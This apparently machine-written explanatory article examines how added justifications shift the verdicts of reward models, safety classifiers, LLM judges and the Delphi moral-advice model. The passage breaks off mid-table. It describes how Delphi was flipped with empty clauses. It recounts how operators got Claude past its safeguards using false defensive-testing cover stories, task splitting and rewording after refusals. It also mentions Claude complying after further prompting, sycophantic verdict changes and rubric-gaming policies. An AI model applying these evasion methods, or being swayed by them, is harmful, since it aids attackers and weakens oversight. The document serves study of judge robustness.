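# How added justifications change the verdicts of reward models, safety classifiers and AI judges

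## What these judges are and what counts as an appended justification

A learned judge is a trained model that outputs a verdict or score on an answer, a request or a described action. AI developers use these models because paying people to rate every piece of text is slow and expensive. Some learned judges produce the scores used to train a chatbot. Others rank finished chatbots or block harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. Members of the public also use learned judges, for example when they describe a family quarrel to a chatbot and ask who was in the wrong.

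The items these judges assess often come with an appended justification, which is text that argues for a favourable verdict without changing the item itself. Examples include an explanation attached to an answer, a reason given for a request, and a narrator's assurance, added to the story of a quarrel, that they meant no harm. Whether a justification should affect the verdict depends on the case. Testing whether it does requires attention to what the judge takes as input, what it outputs, and how consistent its verdicts are without the justification.

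### Four kinds of learned judge

A reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs a single score, r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to build one. Developers add a small output layer to a pretrained language model, then train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred response marked in each pair. They mainly use the reward model to train another model, the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use the score to pick the best of several candidate responses.

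The score has no natural zero. It gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to the power r gives the form that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

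Training adjusts the model so that this probability is high for the pairs in the data. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives 50%. If adding a sentence to answer A then raises its score by 0.8 points, the probability becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%, even though the rest of the answer is unchanged. The same sentence changes the probability much less when one answer is already far ahead. For an answer that led by 3 points, it rises from about 95% to 98%. If both answers gain 0.8 points from an added sentence, the probability stays the same, because it depends only on the difference between their scores.

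Two features of this design matter for justifications. First, the output layer usually computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token (a word or fragment of a word) of the text, so the answer and any remarks about it are scored together. Second, the score reduces every dimension of quality to one number, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limitation. A developer who sees a score rise by 0.8 cannot tell from the number whether better content or a more confident tone raised it.

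An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade, compare or label text. It takes instructions, a question and one or more answers, and outputs a score, a letter or a label, often with an explanation. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Under this prompt, the judge must compare two answers on qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignore their length and order, and end with a letter for the winner or for a tie. With other prompts, the judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10. Researchers use LLM judges to run leaderboards and to produce the preference data used to train reward models.

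LLM judges also supply the training reward directly, mostly for tasks where no program can check the answer. In one set-up in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward for a response is its average win rate against the policy's other responses to the same prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, and in one version used the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. The practice has probably spread well beyond research papers. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) cite technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that commercial developers build rubric-like criteria into their training, though the documentation is patchy.

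A safety classifier decides whether a request or a response is harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that reads only the user's request, before the chatbot responds, and outputs a safe or unsafe verdict with a policy category. The classifier in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) accepts a request, a response or both. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also take in a policy, which the developer writes and can change at will. The output may be a probability instead of a label, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes classifiers of that type among the ways to detect misuse at Google DeepMind. Large services may run several classifiers in sequence. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe of the chatbot's internal activity that takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes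 suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

The remaining kind is the moral-judgment model, which judges conduct from a description. It may be a model built for the purpose or an ordinary chatbot. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used four general-purpose models. They collected 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had each model blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to judge. Unlike arithmetic grading, moral judgment has no answer key, and all the model's information about the dispute comes from the narrator.

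### Verdict shift and the noise floor

The verdict shift is the difference between a judge's verdicts on the same item with and without the appended justification:

verdict shift = verdict(item + justification) − verdict(item)

The effect of an added justification on a score is measured in points. For a label, the effect is a change of category, and over many items researchers report the share of labels that changed. The two measures don't always match. The maker of Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns probabilities, recommends blocking a message when the probability of harm reaches 0.70 and sending it to a human reviewer from 0.35. Under these cut-offs alone, a sentence that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.75 leaves the message blocked, while one that lowers it from 0.72 to 0.68 sends the message to a reviewer instead.

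Reliably measuring the effect of an added justification requires holding everything else fixed. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image, the question about it and the proposed answer the same, and varies only the accompanying explanation. The judges choose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The paper also includes two control texts, generic filler in the shape of an explanation and a real explanation taken from a different question in the same field. If filler moved the verdicts as far as a relevant explanation did, the cause would be the presence of extra text and not its support for the answer.

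Even in a perfectly designed experiment, some verdicts can change by chance, because an LLM judge usually picks its words partly at random. The rate at which verdicts change on identical inputs is the noise floor. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent each unaltered case to their judges two more times and counted changed decisions. Their five LLM judges, which included GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, changed between 4.0% and 8.6% of their decisions. Jev changed 1.0% on one task and none on another. The researchers point out that a 5% attack success rate is therefore meaningless for a judge that changes 8% of its decisions without an attack, while for Jev almost all of that 5% would be due to the attack. Random changes also do not average out in an attack success rate, because it counts only items that the judge initially blocked, so they can raise the rate but never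 lower it.

Older and smaller judges seem less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their pair. That figure probably overstates how much verdicts vary by chance alone, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials and one of the judges tended to favour whichever came first. The pairs were also deliberately close in quality. Setting the temperature (the control on random word choice) to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

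The spread around that average matters more than the average. For both judges, the median question had a flip rate of 6% or less, but more than a quarter of the questions exceeded 20%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar pattern in moral verdicts, where their models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of disputes, mostly ambiguous ones. Verdicts on borderline items are therefore the most likely to change, with or without an added justification. A fair test compares the shift on borderline items after a justification is added with the noise on those same items. Repeating each judgment also helps. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 trials was enough, on average, to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

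As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, a reward model computes its score in a single pass without generating any words, so scoring the same text again should give almost the same score. Control texts are still necessary because added length alone could change the score.

A verdict shift well above the noise floor shows that the justification influenced the judge, but not that the judge went wrong. An explanation might lead a judge to accept a correct answer it had wrongly rejected. Cai and colleagues therefore included 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers in their main set, to tell whether a judge had become more accurate or just more likely to say yes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which measures how typing errors and similar noise affect LLM judges, notes the same limit in its own flip rate. The rate compares verdicts with the judge's earlier decisions rather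 than with the truth, so it measures how stable the verdicts are and not whether they are correct.

### Five kinds of appended justification

Sorting justifications by what they assert makes the experiments on them easier to compare. Most justifications fall into five kinds.

| Kind | Judged item | Text added in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A request for the common side effects of a cough syrup | "It is for a leaflet I am writing." |
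| Mitigating clause | Leaving a party without saying goodbye | "...if it makes the evening easier for everyone." |
| Declared good intention | Tidying a colleague's desk without asking | "I only wanted to help." |
| Claim that the answer is correct or complete | A summary of a long article | "This summary covers every main point." |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | The answer "twelve" to a question about the number of chairs in a photograph | "There are three rows of four." |

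In practice, these justifications differ in whether the judge can check them. A judge with the article can test the claim that the summary is complete, and one with the photograph can count the rows. But a judge can't verify a purpose or motive from the text, and can only guess how a quiet exit would affect the other guests.

An explanation also gives the judge particulars to examine, while a bare claim adds nothing new. Those particulars may be false; for example, the rows of chairs may actually be rows of five. Shan and Shao describe policies that learn to make bare claims by repeating a rubric's words, such as stating that they have ensured safety, without doing what the rubric asks. Cai and colleagues used three kinds of explanation: reasoning that a model produced together with its answer, a plain justification that it wrote afterwards, and arguments built on 41 named persuasion techniques.

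### Orders to the judge, and new facts

Prompt injection is text inside the judged material that gives the judge an order, such as a command to disregard its instructions. Li and colleagues treat orders and reasons as separate families of attack. In their test of request filtering, telling the judge to ignore its question got no requests past any of the six judges they compared. The distinction matters in practice because the remedy for injection is to make the model treat everything in the judged material as data, not as commands. A judge that did this perfectly would still have to decide how much weight to give a reason, since a reason is data. Forged records, such as a false note that an earlier check has cleared an email, also fall outside the five kinds, because they fake evidence and don't argue for a verdict.

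New facts are harder to separate from justifications. If the guest left without a goodbye because the hosts had gone to bed, the judge is evaluating a different act and should reconsider. Mitigating clauses are borderline, since "if it makes the evening easier for everyone" can be read as a stipulated fact about the evening. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva faced this difficulty with the sentences they added to their disputes. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds almost no information about what happened, whereas "They've done this kind of thing before" adds a history of similar behavior. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered disputes and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict, but a model that shifts blame after such a history is added may be responding to evidence.

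A sentence added to justify a request can also change what the person is asking for, making the request milder. Li and colleagues found that one addition, which gave a teaching purpose and narrowed the request to a general explanation, got many harmful requests past the LLM judges. When they tested the two parts separately, the narrower request reproduced the whole effect on those judges, and the teaching purpose alone had no effect.

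## Case reports: the Delphi moral-advice website and false purposes given to chatbots

On 14 October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle opened a website called Ask Delphi, where anyone could type in a situation or a question and get a short moral verdict. The institute meant the site mainly for AI researchers, but according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* it went viral and drew 3 million unique queries in a few weeks. Many visitors were trying to make it fail, and some succeeded by adding a few words to their queries.

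### What Delphi was

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi*, describe training a moral-judgment model, also called Delphi, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. Given a description such as "ignoring a phone call", the model output a phrase ("it's rude") and classed the situation as good, discretionary or bad. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums and advice columns. The team paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge them, as Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) explained.

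Jiang and colleagues presented the model's sensitivity to context as a strength. The model judged mowing the lawn late at night to be rude, but okay "if you live in the middle of nowhere". It judged ignoring the boss's call to be wrong during working hours, but okay in a meeting. Killing a bear was okay to save your child, but bad to please your child. In each of these cases, the extra words supply a fact that most people would want a judge to consider. Another example looks less like a strength in hindsight. The model also said it was okay to ignore a phone call "if you hate the caller", although that clause describes only the feelings of the person ignoring the call.

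### How visitors changed its verdicts

Within a week of Delphi's launch, visitors had found clauses that made it excuse almost anything. An article on techyes (2021) reported that adding "if it makes everyone happy" won approval for any immoral act, including genocide. AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?* reported that adding "if I really want to" led Delphi to condone crimes including murder. A Futurism writer found that Delphi approved of playing loud music at 3 a.m., even with a roommate on an early shift, as long as it made the person playing it happy.

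The best-known example is about genocide. GeekWire reported that Delphi called genocide wrong when asked about it plainly, but okay when the question ended with "if it makes everybody happy?" Dunhill (2021), in *“Ethical AI” Trained To Offer Moral Advice*, repeats a version first reported by Vox, in which a user asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy and Delphi answered "you should".

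These verdict shifts were faults even if the clauses are read as stipulated facts. The victims of a genocide are part of "everybody", so the condition can't be met, and "if I really want to" gives a fact only about the wrongdoer. According to techyes, Delphi also condemned "drunk driving" but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". This shift is harder to interpret because the second version adds an excuse and also replaces "drunk" with "a few beers", and either change could have moved the verdict.

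Added words could also make Delphi's verdicts harsher. Visitors found that adding "without apologizing" led it to call harmless acts rude, including standing still, making pancakes, walking through a door and sitting in a chair. AI Weirdness noted an exception, which was that being a human without apologizing was still acceptable. The same post suggests that people usually mention a missing apology because someone expected one. If the training examples followed that pattern, Delphi would have learned to treat the phrase as a sign of wrongdoing whatever came before it. Simple leniency therefore can't explain how added words changed its verdicts. Delphi seems to have given weight to what a phrase usually accompanies, and too little to whether the phrase made sense for the act.

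The public probing was better evidence than most anecdotes because a visitor could measure a verdict shift directly by submitting the same sentence with and without the clause. Several people also reported that the same kind of clause worked on many different acts, so random variation is an unlikely cause. But people mostly share the failures that shock them, and nobody published how often adding a clause changed nothing. The results were also hard to check later. *Can a machine learn morality?* (2021) points out that Delphi's answers sometimes changed because its developers updated the software. Dunhill found that the genocide answer had gone by 4 November.

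### How a model with 92% accuracy could fail this way

Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi's judgments were up to 92.1% accurate according to human raters. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, scored 52.3% without special preparation and 83.9% with the team's best prompts. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later journal version, reported 92.8% for Delphi on examples held back from training, against 79.5% for GPT-4. Accuracy was lower on the public site, at "a little over 80%" according to GeekWire. If that rate held across all 3 million queries, slightly fewer than 600,000 of them got a bad answer.

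The model could score highly and still fail in this way because the held-back test examples came from the same collection as the training examples. The score therefore estimates how the model will do on similar material, which is short, mostly sincere descriptions of ordinary life. Such descriptions rarely attach a cheerful condition to something like a massacre. If one test item in 200 paired a serious wrong with an empty excuse, and the model got every one of them wrong, its accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, but a visitor who knew which clause to add could produce the failure at will.

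Accuracy is also measured one item at a time, whereas detecting a verdict shift requires comparing two versions of the same item. Some of the 2021 examples do add details that shouldn't change the verdict. Delphi rated driving a friend to the airport as good, both with and without the words "with your car". But a neutral detail like this gives no reason for any verdict, so the result is little evidence of how Delphi responds to excuses.

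The training that made Delphi sensitive to real context may also have made it vulnerable to empty excuses. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues compared a model trained only on simple acts ("speaking") with one trained on a mixture that included acts in context ("speaking loudly in a library"). The model trained on the mixture was more accurate (89.7% against 87.1%), even though its training set was seven times smaller. Yejin Choi, who led the project, told GeekWire that without the complex cases Delphi lost its ability to reason, and that the team did not know exactly why. The model may have learned that an "if" or "because" clause often excuses an act, but much less about which excuses are good enough for which acts.

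The developers had noticed a mild form of this before the public did. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes them admitting that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts and saying that "being in a hurry" should never make it acceptable to run a red light. The article adds that some excuses, such as an emergency, are much better. A rule that ignored every excuse would therefore also give wrong answers.

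Delphi's developers tested it in a common way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the tests focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. Researchers have since run controlled tests that add sentences one at a time to descriptions of moral disputes.

### The critique by Talat and colleagues, and the developers' response

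In the most thorough criticism, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (NAACL 2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues set aside Delphi's embarrassing outputs and argued that any model of this type is "unsafe at any accuracy". If they are right, removing the genocide answer would not have made Delphi safe.

Talat and colleagues describe the task of such a model as estimating p(j | s), the probability that a person gives judgment j on reading a text s. They argue that even a perfect estimate would only reproduce what a particular group of people would have said at a particular time. The people who gave the judgments were overwhelmingly white and American in the source datasets that described them. Talat and colleagues argue that an average of these people's opinions is not a system of ethics, because people work out ethics through debate and dissent, which an average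 leaves out. They also found verdicts in the data that were not moral, such as that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", which is a judgment about health.

Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right. Talat and colleagues object that telling a user "it's wrong" is a prescription, whatever data the answer is based on. They add that no one can hold the model accountable for that prescription, because it has no agency.

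Their point about context is the most relevant to appended justifications. Delphi's only information about a situation was the snippet of text it received. Unlike a person hearing the same story, it could not ask questions or doubt the speaker, so whoever wrote the snippet controlled all the evidence, including the evidence in their own favour.

The critique does not fully explain what visitors found. Crowdworkers asked about genocide that makes everybody happy would surely have condemned it, but Delphi approved, so it failed even at the narrower task of predicting what people would say. Better training might fix that failure, but it would not settle whether such predictions can serve as ethics.

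The developers' early replies mostly concerned the site's purpose. Liwei Jiang, the paper's first author, told Futurism that Delphi was a research prototype, "not built to give people advice", and that the team wanted to highlight the gap between human and machine moral reasoning. Choi told GeekWire that it was irrational to see the model as a new moral authority. The team added filters to the output and disclaimers to the site. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* doubted that disclaimers would be enough, because visitors who weren't trying to break the model might never see its flaws and so might trust it more.

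In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues concede some points. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants, and they release the training data without necessarily endorsing the judgments in it. They accept that a model trained on crowd opinion inherits the crowd's prejudices. Their proposed remedy comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that ethical theory should adjust general principles and particular judgments to each other. In practice, this means adding general rules to a model that learns from examples. They still defend teaching machines from a "moral textbook", which Talat and colleagues reject. They also still call Delphi robust to minimal changes in context, citing the bear example. That example supports the claim, but Delphi was not robust to the addition of "if it makes everybody happy", which was also a minimal change.

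### The espionage campaign of 2025

Little depended on Delphi's answers. A chatbot also gives a verdict when it decides whether to help with a request, but the stakes are higher, and people have an incentive to lie about their purpose to influence the decision.

The best-documented early case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, a tool that lets its model Claude write and run software. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though it sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

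Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. To get around that training, the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. The lie was plausible because security firms do attack their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, and much of the technical work looks the same either way. The difference is whether the owner of the system has agreed, and Claude had no evidence of that beyond the operators' claims. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying the victims.

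Anthropic calls the role-play "the key" to getting Claude's cooperation, but that is difficult to establish from its own account. The operators also used software that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic did not report how Claude responded to the tasks without the cover story, or to the cover story when it could see the whole plan. The splitting could explain much of Claude's cooperation, as narrowing the request explained much of the effect in Li and colleagues' test.

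Outsiders could not settle the question either. The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that the company had released no code, network records or other technical traces that would let others investigate. Such traces would help confirm who the attackers were, but to find out what persuaded the model, researchers would need to read the conversations and, ideally, rerun them without the cover story.

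### Newer cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several more people who misrepresented themselves or their work. One posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while drafting specifications for a naval weapons system. Anthropic concluded that this person was in China and probably worked with a Chinese defence manufacturer. A group in Yemen building guided weapons hid its goals and the products its software was for. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

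Other users changed their wording only after a refusal. Claude objected when an operator running a pro-Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic asked it to score staff partly on political loyalty. The operator then gave the criteria neutral labels and kept the scoring. The builders of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated blander wording whenever Claude refused. These cases come closer to a controlled comparison than the 2025 campaign does, because Claude refused before the rewording and helped after it. They still don't isolate the effect of wording, because a user who rewords a request may also ask for less, and a second attempt may succeed by chance.

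Some of the 2026 cases suggest that a false purpose is often unnecessary. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware split the work into harmless-looking web-development jobs. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the work was split up. In a group of cases linked to Chinese security agencies, one user asked Claude to play an analyst serving the Chinese state, which was close to the truth. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude at first refused in one of those cases but complied after further prompting, and that in another it complied across many sessions without any intervention. If a model helps people who barely disguise what they are doing, then its helping someone with a cover story is weak evidence that the story caused it to help.

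The biology cases differ because the stated purpose may be sincere. One researcher used Claude to redesign toxins within projects framed largely as a search for treatments, and told it to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic found this suspicious but did not claim that the researcher meant harm. The company cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, in which most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. People in that position could give a false purpose without lying, so even an AI model that detected every lie would not catch them.

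In another case, a platform was giving virologists covert access to AI models, and its developer wanted more permissive models to handle the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this after the developer described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The description was partly true, since the developer may well have thought the refusals excessive, but it left out that the requests included work on making a virus more dangerous.

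Anthropic caught these users mostly by looking beyond what they said about themselves. The virology investigation began when a classifier blocked a grant application, and the company looked further partly because the work was to take place at a military institute. In other cases it relied on account records, shared infrastructure and tips from journalists or other AI companies. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. It favours limiting access in these fields to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Developers have also written rules for how models should treat stated purposes that the models can't verify.

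These cases don't show how often false purposes succeed. Anthropic says that the 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable and new. Its separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 has a similar limit, because it covers only people the company caught. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the lies that failed at once and the ones that nobody noticed. Judging how much suspicion would harm honest users would require data on those who gave the same reasons. The nearest thing to a wider sample is a 30-day sweep of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

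## When a stated reason should change a verdict, and why trained judges may overweight it

A judge usually can't check a stated purpose, but the purpose can still be evidence. If honest people state it more often than malicious people do, it should make the judge less suspicious. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds of malice after the claim = odds of malice before the claim × P(claim | malicious) / P(claim | honest)

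The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The claim lowers suspicion if this ratio is below 1, raises it if above 1, and leaves it unchanged if exactly 1.

### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of a class of requests are malicious, and that 40% of honest requesters and 20% of malicious ones say they need the help for their profession. Out of 10,000 requests, 500 are malicious and 9,500 are honest. Of these, 100 of the malicious requests and 3,800 of the honest ones include the claim, so a request that includes it has a 2.6% chance of being malicious (100 in 3,900). That is about half the original 5%, so a judge that ignored the claim would be wasting information. The absence of the claim raises the chance to 6.6%, since 400 of the 6,100 requests without it are malicious.

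Now suppose malicious requesters learn that the claim works, and all of them start to make it. The claim then comes with 500 malicious requests and the same 3,800 honest ones, so the chance that a request containing it is malicious is 500 in 4,300, or 11.6%. The claim used to halve the risk and now more than doubles it, although honest people have not changed their behaviour. How far the claim should change a judge's verdict therefore depends on who is using it at the time, and the judge can't find that out from the request.

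Whether the new probability should change the verdict depends on the stakes. If helping a malicious requester does H times as much harm as helping an honest one does good, the judge should help only when the chance of malice is below 1 / (1 + H). If H is 24, the cut-off is 4%, so the judge should refuse a request without the professional claim (5% chance of malice) and help if the request includes it (2.6%). If H is 999, the cut-off is 0.1%, so the judge should refuse either way, even though the claim still halves the risk. At the 4% cut-off, the claim no longer justifies helping once about 32% of malicious requesters make it.

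### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and can't be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when a listener should believe such a message. In their example, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. The company can take her word if she would enjoy only the job that suits her, because then she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

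Requests for dangerous help resemble the case of the better-paid job, because honest and malicious requesters both want the judge to say yes. The 2.6% in the worked example depends on most malicious requesters not lying. That can happen, since Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. But malicious requesters could start lying more often once they know that it works.

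Ignoring every unverifiable claim would also be a mistake. Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) where the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when the two sides' interests partly conflict, the speaker can still convey rough information by reporting which of several ranges the truth falls in. Sally might be tempted to exaggerate her ability a little, but if the company recognises only a few broad levels, even the smallest lie available may put her in a job she can't do.

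A chatbot can sometimes reduce the incentive to lie by treating the stated purpose partly as a narrower request. If someone says they need information for a school leaflet, the chatbot can give them information suited to a leaflet. That serves an honest requester well but is of little use to someone who wanted technical detail.

### The case for being open to reasons

A judge can only accept or reject a claim about motive, but it can examine the steps of an argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, explain why the law requires judges to consider arguments. Courts must hear both sides, and a hearing is pointless if it can't affect the outcome. But judges must also decide for themselves, or cases would go to whoever hired the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis argue that someone is a bad judge if no argument can change their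 mind, or if they always side with the latest or most convincing speaker.

To find out where language models fall between these extremes, Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed on each case, which suggested that competent experts could reach either answer. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote ten short arguments for each side of each case, for a total of 1,200. They wrote half of these after reading a summary of what the real lawyers had argued.

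The judges were 20 model set-ups that differed in size and in how much reasoning they did before answering. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, then named the winner. The two arguments came from different advocates and appeared in random order. The experiment had about 24,000 trials.

These cases have no agreed right answer, so the researchers could not count errors. They measured how far the verdict depended on which model had written the arguments:

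persuadability = |wins for advocate A − wins for advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so a judge that considered only the facts and the law would rule for each advocate about half the time and score 0. A judge that always ruled for the same advocate would score 0.5.

Every judge was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

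Most of the large proprietary models had low scores, but a small model, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, had the lowest. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials. This suggests that it could hardly distinguish between the arguments, so its low score probably doesn't reflect firm judgments.

Reversing the order changed some verdicts for every judge, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the least affected at 11%. The researchers conclude that this is more than ordinary inconsistency, because most judges were more consistent than this when they saw no arguments. But that comparison underestimates noise for some judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual verdict about 8% of the time, which means two of its runs could disagree up to 15% of the time, so noise alone could explain its 11%. Noise can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which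 repeated its usual verdict 97% of the time but changed 18% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

A further experiment removed the opposing advocate, which made it more like the usual case of an appended justification. Each judge decided a case from the facts alone, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict 7% of the time and Qwen3-32B 93% of the time. GPT-5 nano, which had seemed hard to persuade, changed 82% of its verdicts. A judge with a low score in a two-sided contest may therefore still be swayed by a one-sided argument.

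Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when it saw only the facts and the new argument, but 55% when the conversation also included its own earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with the user.

Changing a verdict in response to a better argument is a virtue only if the argument's content caused the change, and the evidence on that is suggestive. In eight contests between two versions of the same advocate, the version that had read the real lawyers' arguments always won more often, though usually only slightly (51% to 68% of the time). Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed with each other on only 100. Both graduates and the judge models rated GPT-5.1 highest. The judge models also consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The models were probably responding in part to features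 that the graduates did not value.

The experiment can't show whether hearing arguments improved the decisions, and it included no human judges for comparison. Suttle and Lillis regard how persuadable a judge should be as ultimately a political question. But when a requester states a purpose, Bayes' rule determines, at least in principle, how much the claim should change the judge's estimate of the risk, and a judge that changes its estimate by more than that is overweighting the claim. If a judge in the worked example cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, it would be treating the professional claim as about ten times as common among honest requesters as among malicious ones, when it is only twice as common.

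There are at least three ways training could make a judge overweight a stated reason. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, but mostly with features other than justifications.

### Justifications in the training data

A reward model tends to reward whatever the preferred answers in its training pairs have more of. Careful writers often give reasons, so good answers may include reasons more often than bad ones. A model trained on such pairs could learn to reward the presence of a reason without learning to tell good reasons from poor ones, as Delphi may have done.

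*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) tested this explanation on five other features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. It first examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, human annotators had preferred that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had preferred it 54.4% of the time.

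They then had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and showed the pairs to people and to four reward models trained on that dataset. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, even though the dataset was only slightly imbalanced on jargon.

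A correlation can't establish that the training data caused the error, but the researchers also changed the data. They created new training pairs in which only the worse answer had the feature, and trained the reward models further on them. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. This shows that training data can weaken a model's preference for a surface feature, and makes it more likely that training data created the preference.

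Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Moya and colleagues that a model can keep relying on misleading features even with unlimited preference data, because the reliance comes from the make-up of the data rather than its amount. It is still a conjecture that judges overweight justifications for this reason. Testing it would mean counting how often justifications accompany preferred answers, changing that proportion and retraining the judge.

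### Human raters who respond to reasons

A judge may also overweight stated reasons because the people whose preferences it learns to predict do so. Even a judge that imitated them perfectly would then make the same mistake.

The best-known evidence that people do this is a photocopier experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. They asked 120 adults who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York to let them go first, giving no reason, an empty reason or a real one. The favour counted as small if the asker had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and as big if the asker had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

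| Reason given | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty: "because I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
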